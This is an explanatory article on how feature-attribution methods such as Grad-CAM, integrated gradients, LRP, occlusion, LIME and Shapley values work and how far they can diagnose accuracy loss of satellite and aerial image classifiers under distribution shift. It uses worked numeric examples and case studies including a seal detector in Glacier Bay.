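# Using feature attribution to diagnose why image classifiers fail on new satellite and aerial imagery

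## Image classifiers, new imagery and what a diagnosis claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Governments, companies and scientists use classifiers on satellite, aerial and radar images to track things such as crops, buildings and disasters. These classifiers often lose accuracy when the sensor, place or season changes. Feature attribution is one way to investigate why. It scores how important each part of an image was to one prediction, so an analyst can check, for example, whether a crop classifier responded to the field or to the cloud shadow beside it.

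A satellite or aerial image usually arrives as a tile too large to classify at once, so software first cuts it into small crops, often a few hundred pixels on a side. The classifier gives each crop a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for "contains a solar panel". The operator sets a threshold, and crops that score above it go onto a map, into a registry of installations, or into a queue for a person to check. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) distinguishes this task from object detection, which puts a box around each object, and from segmentation, which labels every pixel. Segmentation models have the same problem with new imagery, and some of the best recent evidence comes from them.

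### Counting the errors

One working example is the Internal Waves Service, which looks for internal solitary waves in images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite mission. These waves travel below the surface of the ocean and leave alternating bands of rougher and smoother water above them, which radar can detect. A small neural network picks out likely waves, and experts confirm or reject each one. In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of the network on 30,740 images that they had kept sealed until then. One image in twenty contained a wave, roughly the share they expected in the live stream.

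| | Experts found a wave | Experts found no wave |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 1,271 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) |
| Score below the threshold | 266 (false negatives) | 29,103 (true negatives) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts:

- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real waves that the classifier caught: 1,271 / (1,271 + 266) = 0.827.
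- The false positive rate is the share of wave-free images that it flagged anyway: 100 / (100 + 29,103) = 0.0034.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really held a wave: 1,271 / (1,271 + 100) = 0.927.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.874. It is high only when both are high.

The classifier's plain accuracy, the share of all images it got right, is 0.988. This is weak evidence of skill, because a program that always answered "no wave" would score 0.95.

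Precision depends on how common the target is, which matters for any diagnosis. On equal numbers of images with and without waves, the same network's precision rises to 0.996, because there are far fewer wave-free images to flag by mistake. The service's previous network had a precision of 0.794 on a balanced test but only 0.192 on the images that experts had reviewed in operation, at the same threshold and with almost the same recall. A rarer target is enough to produce most of that fall, so an analyst who tried to explain it by a misused image feature could search for a long time without finding one.

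### Three ways for new images to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. In *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data*, Tuia, Persello and Bruzzone (2016) describe it as a difference between the joint probability distributions P(X, Y) of a source and a target, where X is the image data and Y the labels. Sometimes only P(X) changes, so the images look different but the rule that links an image to its label still holds. In other cases the mix of labels changes as well, as when waves are rare in the new images.

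Researchers usually distinguish three sources of shift in overhead imagery. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024), a study of a solar-panel classifier, lists them as geography, acquisition conditions and ground sampling distance.

New imagery can differ from the training imagery in geography. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize houses by their slate roofs in a rainy region may be applied to a dry region, where roofs are clay tile or flat terraces.

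Acquisition conditions are everything about how an image was taken and processed, including the sensor, light, angle and atmosphere. If two aircraft photograph the same street in the same week, one at noon in clear air and the other through late-afternoon haze, the pixel values will differ even though the houses are the same.

Ground sampling distance is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels, in metres per pixel. A car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels at 0.1 metres per pixel but only 9 at 0.5, so the coarser image loses any detail the size of a wheel arch that the classifier had learned.

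Season fits this scheme badly. The date is part of how the picture was taken, but the ground itself also differs between a bare field in February and a green one in June. The sources of change tend to occur together, since images of a new country often come from a different survey firm, which uses its own camera and flies in a different month.

### Shift in current models

Many researchers have recently placed their hopes in foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on huge image archives, mostly without labels, and then adapt to a task with a modest number of labelled examples. Prithvi, which NASA and IBM developed from Landsat and Sentinel-2 imagery, is among the most widely used. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran the released crop-mapping version unchanged on 37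 scenes in 12 countries. That version was trained to map crops on about 5,000 samples, all from the United States. Its average accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe. However, Europe scores higher than Canada on F1 averaged equally over the classes (0.245 against 0.162), because a few dominant land-cover types raise Canada's accuracy.

Changing only the dates of the input images can lower accuracy, so the decline isn't necessarily an effect of geography. Kolluru and colleagues tested this at eight sites by keeping the place, year and reference map fixed and moving the dates of the three input images outside the growing season. Accuracy fell at all eight. At Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 0.76 to 0.10, while the model's average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. Crop classes kept between 12% and 19% of their in-season F1, whereas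 classes such as open water kept most of theirs, as one would expect if the model separates crops by how they change over a season.

So poor timing alone can reduce performance as much as moving to another continent. It is less clear how much of the European shortfall timing explains. In their abstract, Kolluru and colleagues attribute "much" of the cross-continent decline to timing, but in their results they attribute only "part" of it. The weaker claim seems safer, because their European images already ran from about spring to autumn, much as the American ones did.

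Wider surveys of models also show that pretraining has not solved the problem. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks, with new time periods, places, scales and sensors. The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data whatever their architecture, size or pretraining, and were about as robust as generic vision models. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) kept Africa out of the training data for five environmental tasks, most of them estimates of quantities such as soil acidity, and found that all seven pretrained models generalised poorly to it. Africa is a relevant test because performance often drops most where labelled data are scarce, including in sub-Saharan Africa. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) note this pattern in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, where they argue for detectors of unfamiliar images.

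Shift in the picture quality alone does harm too. In *REOBench* (2025), Earth-observation foundation models lost accuracy noticeably under twelve kinds of image perturbation. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated degradations such as cloud for 15 pretrained networks and one untrained baseline, and all 16 got worse as the degradation grew. Networks pretrained on Earth imagery were no more stable than networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models were still overconfident. (Nobody should expect a model to classify what a thick cloud hides. The worrying part is the confidence.)

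Some evidence does suggest that pretraining can help, although it does not close the performance gap. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2026) found that recent methods designed to generalise across regions performed weakly, and that ordinary training on top of CLIP, a general-purpose foundation model, did better.

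Most of these results come from benchmarks, and *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), a report on the WorldCereal crop-mapping project, describes the use of such models in operational mapping as rare. The wave service is therefore a useful case, even though its network is tiny and is not a foundation model. After the new version went live, experts checked 41,906 images between 22 July and 28 August 2026. Precision was 0.79, against 0.93 on the sealed test, and recall was 0.67, against 0.83. The rarity of waves cannot explain the drop this time, because waves were more common among the checked images than in the sealed test, which should have raised precision. The chance that the network scores a random wave image above a random wave-free one, which does not depend on the threshold or on how common waves are, also fell from 0.993 to 0.933. Pinelo and colleagues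 caution that the checked images were not a random sample of the stream, so the selection may account for some of the drop. They do not identify what in the images accounts for the rest.

### What a diagnosis claims

An accuracy figure alone gives an operator little to act on. Kolluru and colleagues recovered 8.4 percentage points on average by merging 13 classes into 10, without retraining, and at some sites the fix would be to use images from different dates. For the older wave network, the easiest fix was to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 but lowered recall somewhat. Elsewhere the training data may be at fault, and then somebody has to collect more. A fall from 0.65 to 0.40 could call for any of these fixes. Benchmarks often do not narrow down the cause either. *RSPDBench* (2026) criticises existing tests of shift for typically varying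 several factors at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one defect.

Researchers use attribution mostly because they suspect a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a familiar example throughout, a network that learns to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, so the network can score well by classifying the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird in front of a lake. This link between bird and background also exists outside the dataset, whereas other shortcuts are accidents of how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

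Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Someone classifying habitats would want the model to use the background. This makes shortcuts hard to identify in overhead imagery, where an object may cover a handful of pixels and its surroundings are often decent evidence of what it is.

A diagnosis that blames a shortcut may be making any of three claims:

- The reliance claim: the model's output depends on a given feature.
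- The cause claim: this dependence is why accuracy fell on the new images.
- The remedy claim: reducing this dependence would restore accuracy on the new images.

An invented case shows how much they differ. An agency trains a classifier to find poultry barns in aerial photographs of one province, where nearly every barn stands at the end of a pale gravel track. Recall is 0.90 there and 0.60 in the province next door. An analyst's attribution maps give high scores to the tracks. She paints grass over the tracks in a few hundred photographs, and the barn probabilities drop sharply, so the claim that the classifier relies on the tracks is true.

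Now suppose that just as many barns in the neighbouring area have gravel tracks, but a different camera blurs the edges of their roofs. The classifier had been using roof edges as well as gravel. When the analyst sharpens the photographs, the classifier finds most of the barns it had missed. It still depends on gravel, as the maps suggested, but the cause claim is false because gravel had nothing to do with the fall in recall.

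Or suppose that the barns in the neighbouring province stand on dark tarmac lanes. Painting gravel into the images beside the missed barns makes the classifier detect them, so this time the cause claim is true. The agency retrains the classifier on photographs with the gravel tracks painted out. But at this ground sampling distance a barn roof looks much like a machinery shed roof, and without the gravel the classifier has little to tell them apart. At a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable, recall is 0.62 in both provinces. The remedy claim is false, because the gap closed when recall in the home province fell to the neighbouring province's level.

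A successful repair would not prove the diagnosis either. In the province with the blurry camera, retraining on photographs with the gravel painted out might well raise recall just because the painting made the training images more varied. To find out whether the gravel mattered, the agency would need to compare that classifier with one retrained on photographs with patches of the same size painted out in irrelevant areas.

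## How feature attribution assigns importance to parts of an image

The analyst with the poultry barns began with attribution maps, which colour each part of an image by its importance score. The same patch of gravel can score high by one attribution method and near zero by another, even when both are applied correctly, because the methods measure different things. Some calculate how the classifier's output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, some divide the output among the parts of the image, and some measure how the output changes when parts are deleted.

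Every feature attribution method explains a number, usually the classifier's output for one class. This output can be the probability or the raw score that the network computes just before converting scores to probabilities. An analyst studying a false alarm explains the output for the class that the classifier wrongly chose, while one studying a missed barn explains the output for "barn", even though it was low.

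### Gradients

Let f(x) be the network's output on image x, and xᵢ the value of one pixel in one colour band. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes. The oldest kind of attribution map shows the absolute value of this gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, at every pixel. The map takes very little compute, because running the network once forwards and once backwards gives the gradients for the whole image. It tends to look noisy, however, because gradients vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. A common remedy is to add random noise to many copies of the image and average their gradients. The user chooses the amount of noise and the number of copies. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculations to wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes, instead of pixels.

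A gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in a feature, and it can be zero even for a feature that decided the outcome. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of x. A classifier that already gives "solar panel" a probability near 1 may be on a similar plateau, where making the panel slightly bluer doesn't change the output.

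Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image x′, for example an all-black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the two images in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, the difference is 2, and the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

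The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the difference between the output on this image and the output on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and they advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps. Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on it. For example, if a classifier recognises wind turbines by their long shadows, a fully black shadow scores zero with a black baseline. Software defaults can also mislead, because many programs subtract the average brightness from each band before classification, which makes an all-zero input a flat mid-tone image rather than a black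 one.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four sets of conditions that each uniquely identify the method within a defined class. These theorems take the baseline as given, so they don't help an analyst choose one.

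### Grad-CAM and its variants

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Early layers have fine grids and respond to simple features such as edges, while late layers have coarse grids and respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects.

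Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, scores places on these grids instead of pixels. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aₖ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell (i, j) of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
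4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

A place gets a high score when it strongly activates filters whose average effect over the whole image is to raise the class score. Step 4 removes evidence against the class, so a Grad-CAM map for a missed barn cannot show what lowered the barn score.

The averaging in step 3 causes a subtler problem. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that it can make Grad-CAM highlight places that the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient: L(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j). LayerCAM, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also works cell by cell but sets negative gradients to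 zero before it multiplies. An invented network with two feature maps of two cells each is enough to make all three methods disagree:

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| First feature map | activation 2, gradient +3 | activation 2, gradient −1 |
| Second feature map | activation 1, gradient −5 | activation 0, gradient +1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | −2, drawn as 0 |
| LayerCAM | 6 | 0 |

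Grad-CAM averages each map's gradients, which gives the first map a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −2. The left cell then scores 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 and the right cell scores 1 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, so Grad-CAM highlights only the right cell. But if the network's final step adds up gradient times activation, the right cell lowered the class score by 2 and the left cell raised it by 1. HiResCAM recovers exactly these contributions. LayerCAM correctly highlights the left cell but overstates its contribution, because it ignores the second map's evidence against the class.

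HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in one fully connected layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of all the cells. ResNets and DenseNets, two popular designs, average each feature map before that final layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical attribution maps. This applies to a good deal of work on overhead images. For example, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested five attribution methods on three satellite datasets and used ResNets throughout.

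The user's main choice is which layer of the network to use. Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to work on earlier layers, whose finer grids can be combined with the coarse grids of late layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) notes that using earlier layers adds noise, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM becomes much worse at telling classes apart at earlier layers.

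An accurate map may well highlight areas outside the object. Draelos and Carin point out that if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks. An analyst who picks the method whose maps match the objects most closely therefore risks choosing one that hides the shortcut she is looking for.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each unit in a layer holds some "relevance" and divides it among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

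r(s) = Σₜ [z(s, t) / Σₛ′ z(s′, t)] × r(t)

Here z(s, t) is the contribution of unit s to unit t in the next layer. If a unit holds 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. An LRP score is thus a pixel's share of the output, without any explicit baseline image. (DeepLIFT, a related method, does use a baseline and divides up the difference between the two outputs.)

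Dividing a score in proportion to contributions can produce shares larger in size than the score itself when the contributions have opposite signs. If two inputs contributed 3 and −2, the contributions sum to 1, so a score of 0.6 is divided into 1.8 and −1.2. Users therefore choose among modified rules that damp this effect or favour positive contributions. Klotz and colleagues used three different rules, one for each third of the network.

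LRP scores also depend on how a network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, one computing ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and the other ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). LRP gives the inputs different scores in the two networks, whereas integrated gradients gives them the same scores. Two classifiers can therefore have different LRP maps even if they behave identically.

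### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

The remaining methods do not need access to the network's internals. They replace part of the image with a baseline, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy, and record how the output changes.

Occlusion slides a patch across the image and replaces the pixels under it with a baseline value. At each position it computes f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced), and a pixel's score is the average of these differences over all the patches that covered it. The score measures how much the output falls when only the region around that pixel is replaced. The user chooses the patch size, the step between positions and the baseline value. Klotz and colleagues used patches of 50 × 50 pixels in steps of 10, which gives 64 positions on a 120 × 120 pixel image.

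LIME first divides the image into segments of similar colour, called superpixels. It then creates many versions of the image with random sets of segments replaced, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

Each zₘ is 1 if segment m is present and 0 if not, and the weight wₘ is that segment's score. The fit gives more influence to versions that resemble the original image. A LIME score is the average effect of a segment across many partly deleted images, assuming that the effects add up. The user chooses the segmentation, the baseline value, the number of versions and how quickly their influence declines with distance from the original.

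Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a joint gain or cost among several participants. Start from an image in which every region has its baseline value, and restore the regions one at a time. Each region gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Since the credit depends on which regions arrived earlier, the method averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(regions before i, together with i) − v(regions before i)]

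where v is the output with only the listed regions present. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the full image and the baseline, but the two methods can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the entire output of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two along the path. Shapley values give each variable one half. The paper calls the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

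The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of parts. Even one order takes one run of the classifier per part, or 10,000 runs for the pixels of a 100 × 100 image. Analysts therefore sample some of the orders or use a few regions instead of pixels, such as the target and background of a radar image. With 15 regions there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations to run, which is feasible for one image but not for a whole archive.

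Klotz and colleagues timed several of the methods on 120-pixel aerial crops:

| Method | Work for one map | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one forward run, part of a backward run | 0.12 |
| LRP | one forward run, one backward run | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | one run per patch position | 2.04 |
| LIME | one run per altered image, plus the linear fit | 28.63 |

Methods that delete parts of an image more thoroughly, by covering it with random masks, need even more computation. *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025) reports that they take 1,000 to 5,000 model runs to produce one explanation, or tens of millions for 10,000 detected vehicles.

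### An example with two redundant cues

Suppose a classifier looks for aircraft in aerial photographs, and nearly all the aircraft in its training images stand on concrete. An analyst takes one photograph, divides it into the aircraft and the background, and runs the classifier on all four combinations:

| | Background present | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft present | 0.90 | 0.85 |
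| Aircraft replaced | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Occlusion scores a region by how much the classifier's output drops when that region is removed. Removing the aircraft lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.80, a score of 0.10, and removing the background lowers it to 0.85, a score of 0.05. The two scores add up to only 0.15, although the output is 0.80 higher for the full image than for the empty one. Occlusion understates the importance of both regions because either one alone is enough for a confident detection, so the output stays high when only one is removed.

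Each part's Shapley value is its average gain over the two orders in which the parts can be added. Adding the aircraft first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.85, a gain of 0.75. Adding it second raises the output from 0.80 to 0.90, a gain of 0.10. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.425. The background adds 0.70 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so its value is 0.375. The two values add up to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and they show that the classifier can use the concrete.

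LIME can give either answer, depending on a setting. If all four images count equally, the best linear fit has weights of 0.425 and 0.375, the same as the Shapley values. If the user makes influence decline so steeply that the empty image hardly counts, the weights approach 0.10 and 0.05, the same as occlusion. The equal-weight fit also predicts 1.06 for the full photograph, an impossible probability, because a linear model cannot represent two cues that substitute for each other.

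The agency now wants to use the classifier on grass airfields. Neither of the background's scores measures how much the output will fall there. Occlusion suggests an output of 0.85, which is right only if the classifier treats grass like the baseline value. Subtracting the Shapley value gives 0.525, which is not the output for any of the four images. The agency needs the output for an aircraft on grass, which nobody has measured. It could be 0.88 if grass makes no difference to the classifier, or 0.30 if grass in the training images nearly always meant that no aircraft was present.

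The new photographs may also differ in more than the background. Suppose haze makes the aircraft unrecognisable. On concrete the output falls only to 0.80, and the classifier seems robust to haze. If the concrete is gone as well, the output could be as low as 0.10. The background is worth 0.05 when the aircraft is clear and 0.70 when it is not, and no single score per region can express that. (The output of 0.80 for concrete without an aircraft is a warning in itself, since it means false alarms on empty aprons.)

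These results also depend on the baseline value. If the analyst had replaced the background with blurred concrete instead of black, the 0.85 and the 0.10 might both have been different. The replacement itself can also affect the output. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle in a photograph of farmland, the output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Occlusion would give that patch of field a negative score, as if the crops there were evidence against farmland. The classifier probably responded unpredictably because its training images contained no black rectangles. There is no neutral way to delete part of a photograph, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with two or three baseline values and distrust any score that changes a lot.

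### What overhead images make harder

Researchers designed most of these methods for everyday photographs, in which one large object typically stands in front of a background, but objects in overhead images are often tiny. A standard ResNet shrinks an image by a factor of 32, so a crop 120 pixels wide becomes a grid of about 4 × 4 cells. On Sentinel-2 images at 10 metres per pixel, each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers a square about 320 metres wide. The map can't separate a barn from the track beside it, although smooth enlargement makes it look far more precise than it is. Occlusion with a large patch has the same problem. A 50-pixel patch at 0.5 metres per pixel covers a 25-metre square, which removes a car together with the road around it.

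Enlargement can also put importance in the wrong place. It treats each cell as representing only the matching square of the image, but a cell in a late layer responds to a much wider area, called its receptive field. Ben Hassine, who studied a vehicle detector on aerial photographs, proposes computing the gradient of each important cell with respect to the original pixels and drawing the area that influenced the cell instead. Some of the faults Ben Hassine found in standard maps occur only in detectors, where a single cell produces each box, but the receptive-field problem applies to classifiers too. It also limits HiResCAM's guarantee, which covers cells of the feature map and not the pixels that influenced them.

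Grad-CAM can also miss objects when an image contains several of the same kind. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which it highlighted only one. They attribute this to the averaging of gradients, which gives each feature map a single weight for all the objects. That explanation cannot apply to the last layer of a ResNet, where the gradients within each feature map are already equal at every position. There, an aeroplane can be missing from the map only because it activated the relevant filters less strongly than the highlighted one did.

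Many classes in overhead images, such as forest, cropland and open water, are textures or colours rather than objects. They may fill the entire scene, so the image contains hundreds of redundant cues, compared with two in the aircraft example. A 50-pixel patch hides about 17% of a 120-pixel crop of forest, and the rest still looks like forest. Every patch therefore gets a low occlusion score, even though the classifier relies only on the trees. LIME has the same problem. Unless it replaces most of the segments, the classifier's output barely changes, and the linear fit assigns small, nearly equal weights across the image.

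LRP has a different problem with large classes, because it divides a fixed total among the pixels. In one image reported by Klotz and colleagues, the classifier gave farmland and buildings similar scores. The farmland covered more ground, so its pixels received at most 0.02 each, compared with 0.18 for the buildings. Someone comparing the raw values could easily conclude that the farmland mattered less.

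Satellite sensors often record more than the three bands of a colour photograph. Klotz and colleagues used ten Sentinel-2 bands for one of their datasets. A baseline of zero makes little physical sense for many satellite bands, because some near-infrared light is always present and no real surface produces a zero in a thermal band. The average value of each band is a safer baseline, though it can still produce combinations of values that no real surface would reflect.

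When images have extra bands, a map with one score per pixel also can't show which bands the classifier used. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP give every pixel a separate score in each band, but researchers usually add these scores together to draw one map, so a positive score in one band can cancel a negative score in another. Grad-CAM doesn't produce separate scores for the bands because the network mixes them long before the last layer. To learn whether a crop classifier depends on near-infrared light, an analyst can keep each band's scores separate, or replace the near-infrared band across the whole image and run the classifier again.

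## Explanations of errors on field imagery

In the most common kind of attribution study, researchers run a trained model on real monitoring images, pick out its mistakes and draw attribution maps for them. If the maps keep highlighting the same thing, such as shadows or dark ice, the researchers conclude that it causes the errors and suggest collecting more training images of it. This takes little extra work because the team already has the test images. But those images usually come from the same survey as the training images, so the researchers are predicting that the model will fail in new conditions without having observed it there.

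### A seal detector in Glacier Bay

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN network on drone photographs of harbour seals resting on floating glacier ice in Glacier Bay National Park, Alaska. They then examined the network with several attribution methods. Faster R-CNN detects objects rather than classifying whole images, so the attribution maps explain the confidence score of each box it draws.

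The team kept 76 of the dataset's 1,974 images for testing. The detector did very well on them, with a mean average precision of 0.98 under a lenient rule for how closely a box must fit the seal. Mean average precision summarises precision and recall across all thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how often the strongest pixel of a map fell inside a labelled seal box, and what share of the mid- to high-scoring pixels did:

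| Method | Boxes containing the strongest pixel | Share of high-scoring pixels inside boxes |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 125 of 132 (94.70%) | 67.69% |
| LIME | 122 of 132 (92.42%) | 48.76% |
| HiResCAM | 92 of 132 (69.70%) | 58.56% |

They take this as evidence that the detector relies on the animals rather than the ice. However, the methods give different results for the same detector and images. For at least 33 of the 132 boxes, LayerCAM's strongest pixel was inside the box and HiResCAM's was outside it. A team that had used only HiResCAM might have reported that the detector relied on the surroundings for nearly a third of the seals.

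It is hard to say which method to believe. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover detectors, because they have much more than one fully connected layer after the feature maps. On one aerial photograph of vehicles, Ben Hassine found that HiResCAM ranked pixels worse than Grad-CAM did, but with a different detector. The disagreement may also be partly trivial, because the feature maps are coarse and a peak can miss a small seal by one cell without indicating that the detector relies on the background.

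The high scores are also weak evidence that the detector relied on the seals themselves. Zhou and colleagues had modified LIME to give more weight to segments in or near a detection box and to suppress distant ones, so its strongest pixel would tend to fall in a box whatever the detector used. Faster R-CNN has a similar effect on the other two methods because it classifies each box from the feature-map cells inside it, which leaves the gradients close to zero elsewhere. But the receptive fields of those cells extend well beyond the box, so the surrounding ice can still affect the detector's classification score through cells that the map places on the seal.

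### Editing the seals

Zhou and colleagues also altered the images to find which regions the detector's confidence depended on. Their program divided each image into superpixels and kept those that overlapped the seal's box, adding a thin ring around the box if there were too few. It replaced one superpixel at a time, choosing whichever lowered the confidence most, and stopped when the confidence fell below 0.5 or after 80 rounds.

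Masking the superpixels with a flat background colour removed 97.33% of the detections, while random noise removed 80.00% and blur only 21.33%. These percentages fit 73, 60 and 16 images out of 75, not 76. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on intact body contours and coherent patterns rather than on contextual shortcuts.

The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since the detector needs something inside the box. The second half doesn't follow, because the program never edited the background beyond the thin ring. If the detector required both a seal-like shape and pale ice around it, masking the seal would remove the detection just as reliably, and the dependence on ice would go unnoticed.

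Zhou and colleagues also concede that the detector may have reacted to the unfamiliar look of the edited images. Blur is the gentlest of the three edits, but its result is ambiguous because a coarse outline may be enough for the detector, or the blur may have been too weak to hide a seal.

A companion study, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), dealt with both problems, although for a different detector, YOLOv9. The researchers used an image generator to paint realistic ice or water over the seals, which left no detections in 36 of 44 images. They also pasted the original seals onto 15 kinds of generated background, from deserts to offices, and the detector lost all its detections in only 42 of 660 composites. These losses were much more common on beaches (31.8%) and rocky ground (18.2%).

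This is decent evidence that YOLOv9 can recognise a seal without ice around it. It doesn't show whether Faster R-CNN can, since that model may have learned something else from the same photographs. It is also weak evidence about black ice, which causes false alarms, because black ice was not among the 15 backgrounds and the pasted seals mostly tested for misses. A more relevant test replaced seals with boats. The generator produced 20 convincing boats, and YOLOv9 still detected 10 of them as seals.

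### Would the detector fail where black ice is common?

The Faster R-CNN detector's false alarms included four dark shapes at image edges, one dark shape in open water and several patches of black ice (clear ice that looks dark from above). One detection counted as a false alarm was a real seal that the annotators had missed. All three attribution methods highlighted the black ice. Zhou and colleagues infer that the detector may not generalise well to places with a lot of black ice or with rock mixed into the ice.

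The maps add little to this inference. The detector's box already showed that it had mistaken black ice for a seal, and the maps don't show which property of the ice was responsible. Zhou and colleagues blame a low-level visual similarity between seals and dark ice. A follow-up by the same group, *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026), discusses a false alarm on dark ice and points to the ice's curve, which resembles a seal's body. A map that highlights the dark patch is consistent with both explanations. If darkness alone triggers the detector, a fjord full of black ice will produce false alarms everywhere, but there may be only a few if the ice must also have the right curve.

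The forecast also depends on a number that nobody obtains by inspecting errors, namely how many patches of black ice the detector correctly ignored. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey area contains 100 seals, of which the detector finds 97, and that it flags one in every 200 patches of black ice:

| Patches of black ice | Share flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.95 |
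| 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.98 |

The same few false alarms in a test set could be followed by a collapse in precision on field imagery or by no noticeable change. To tell which, the team would have to count the black ice in its test images, which doesn't require an attribution method.

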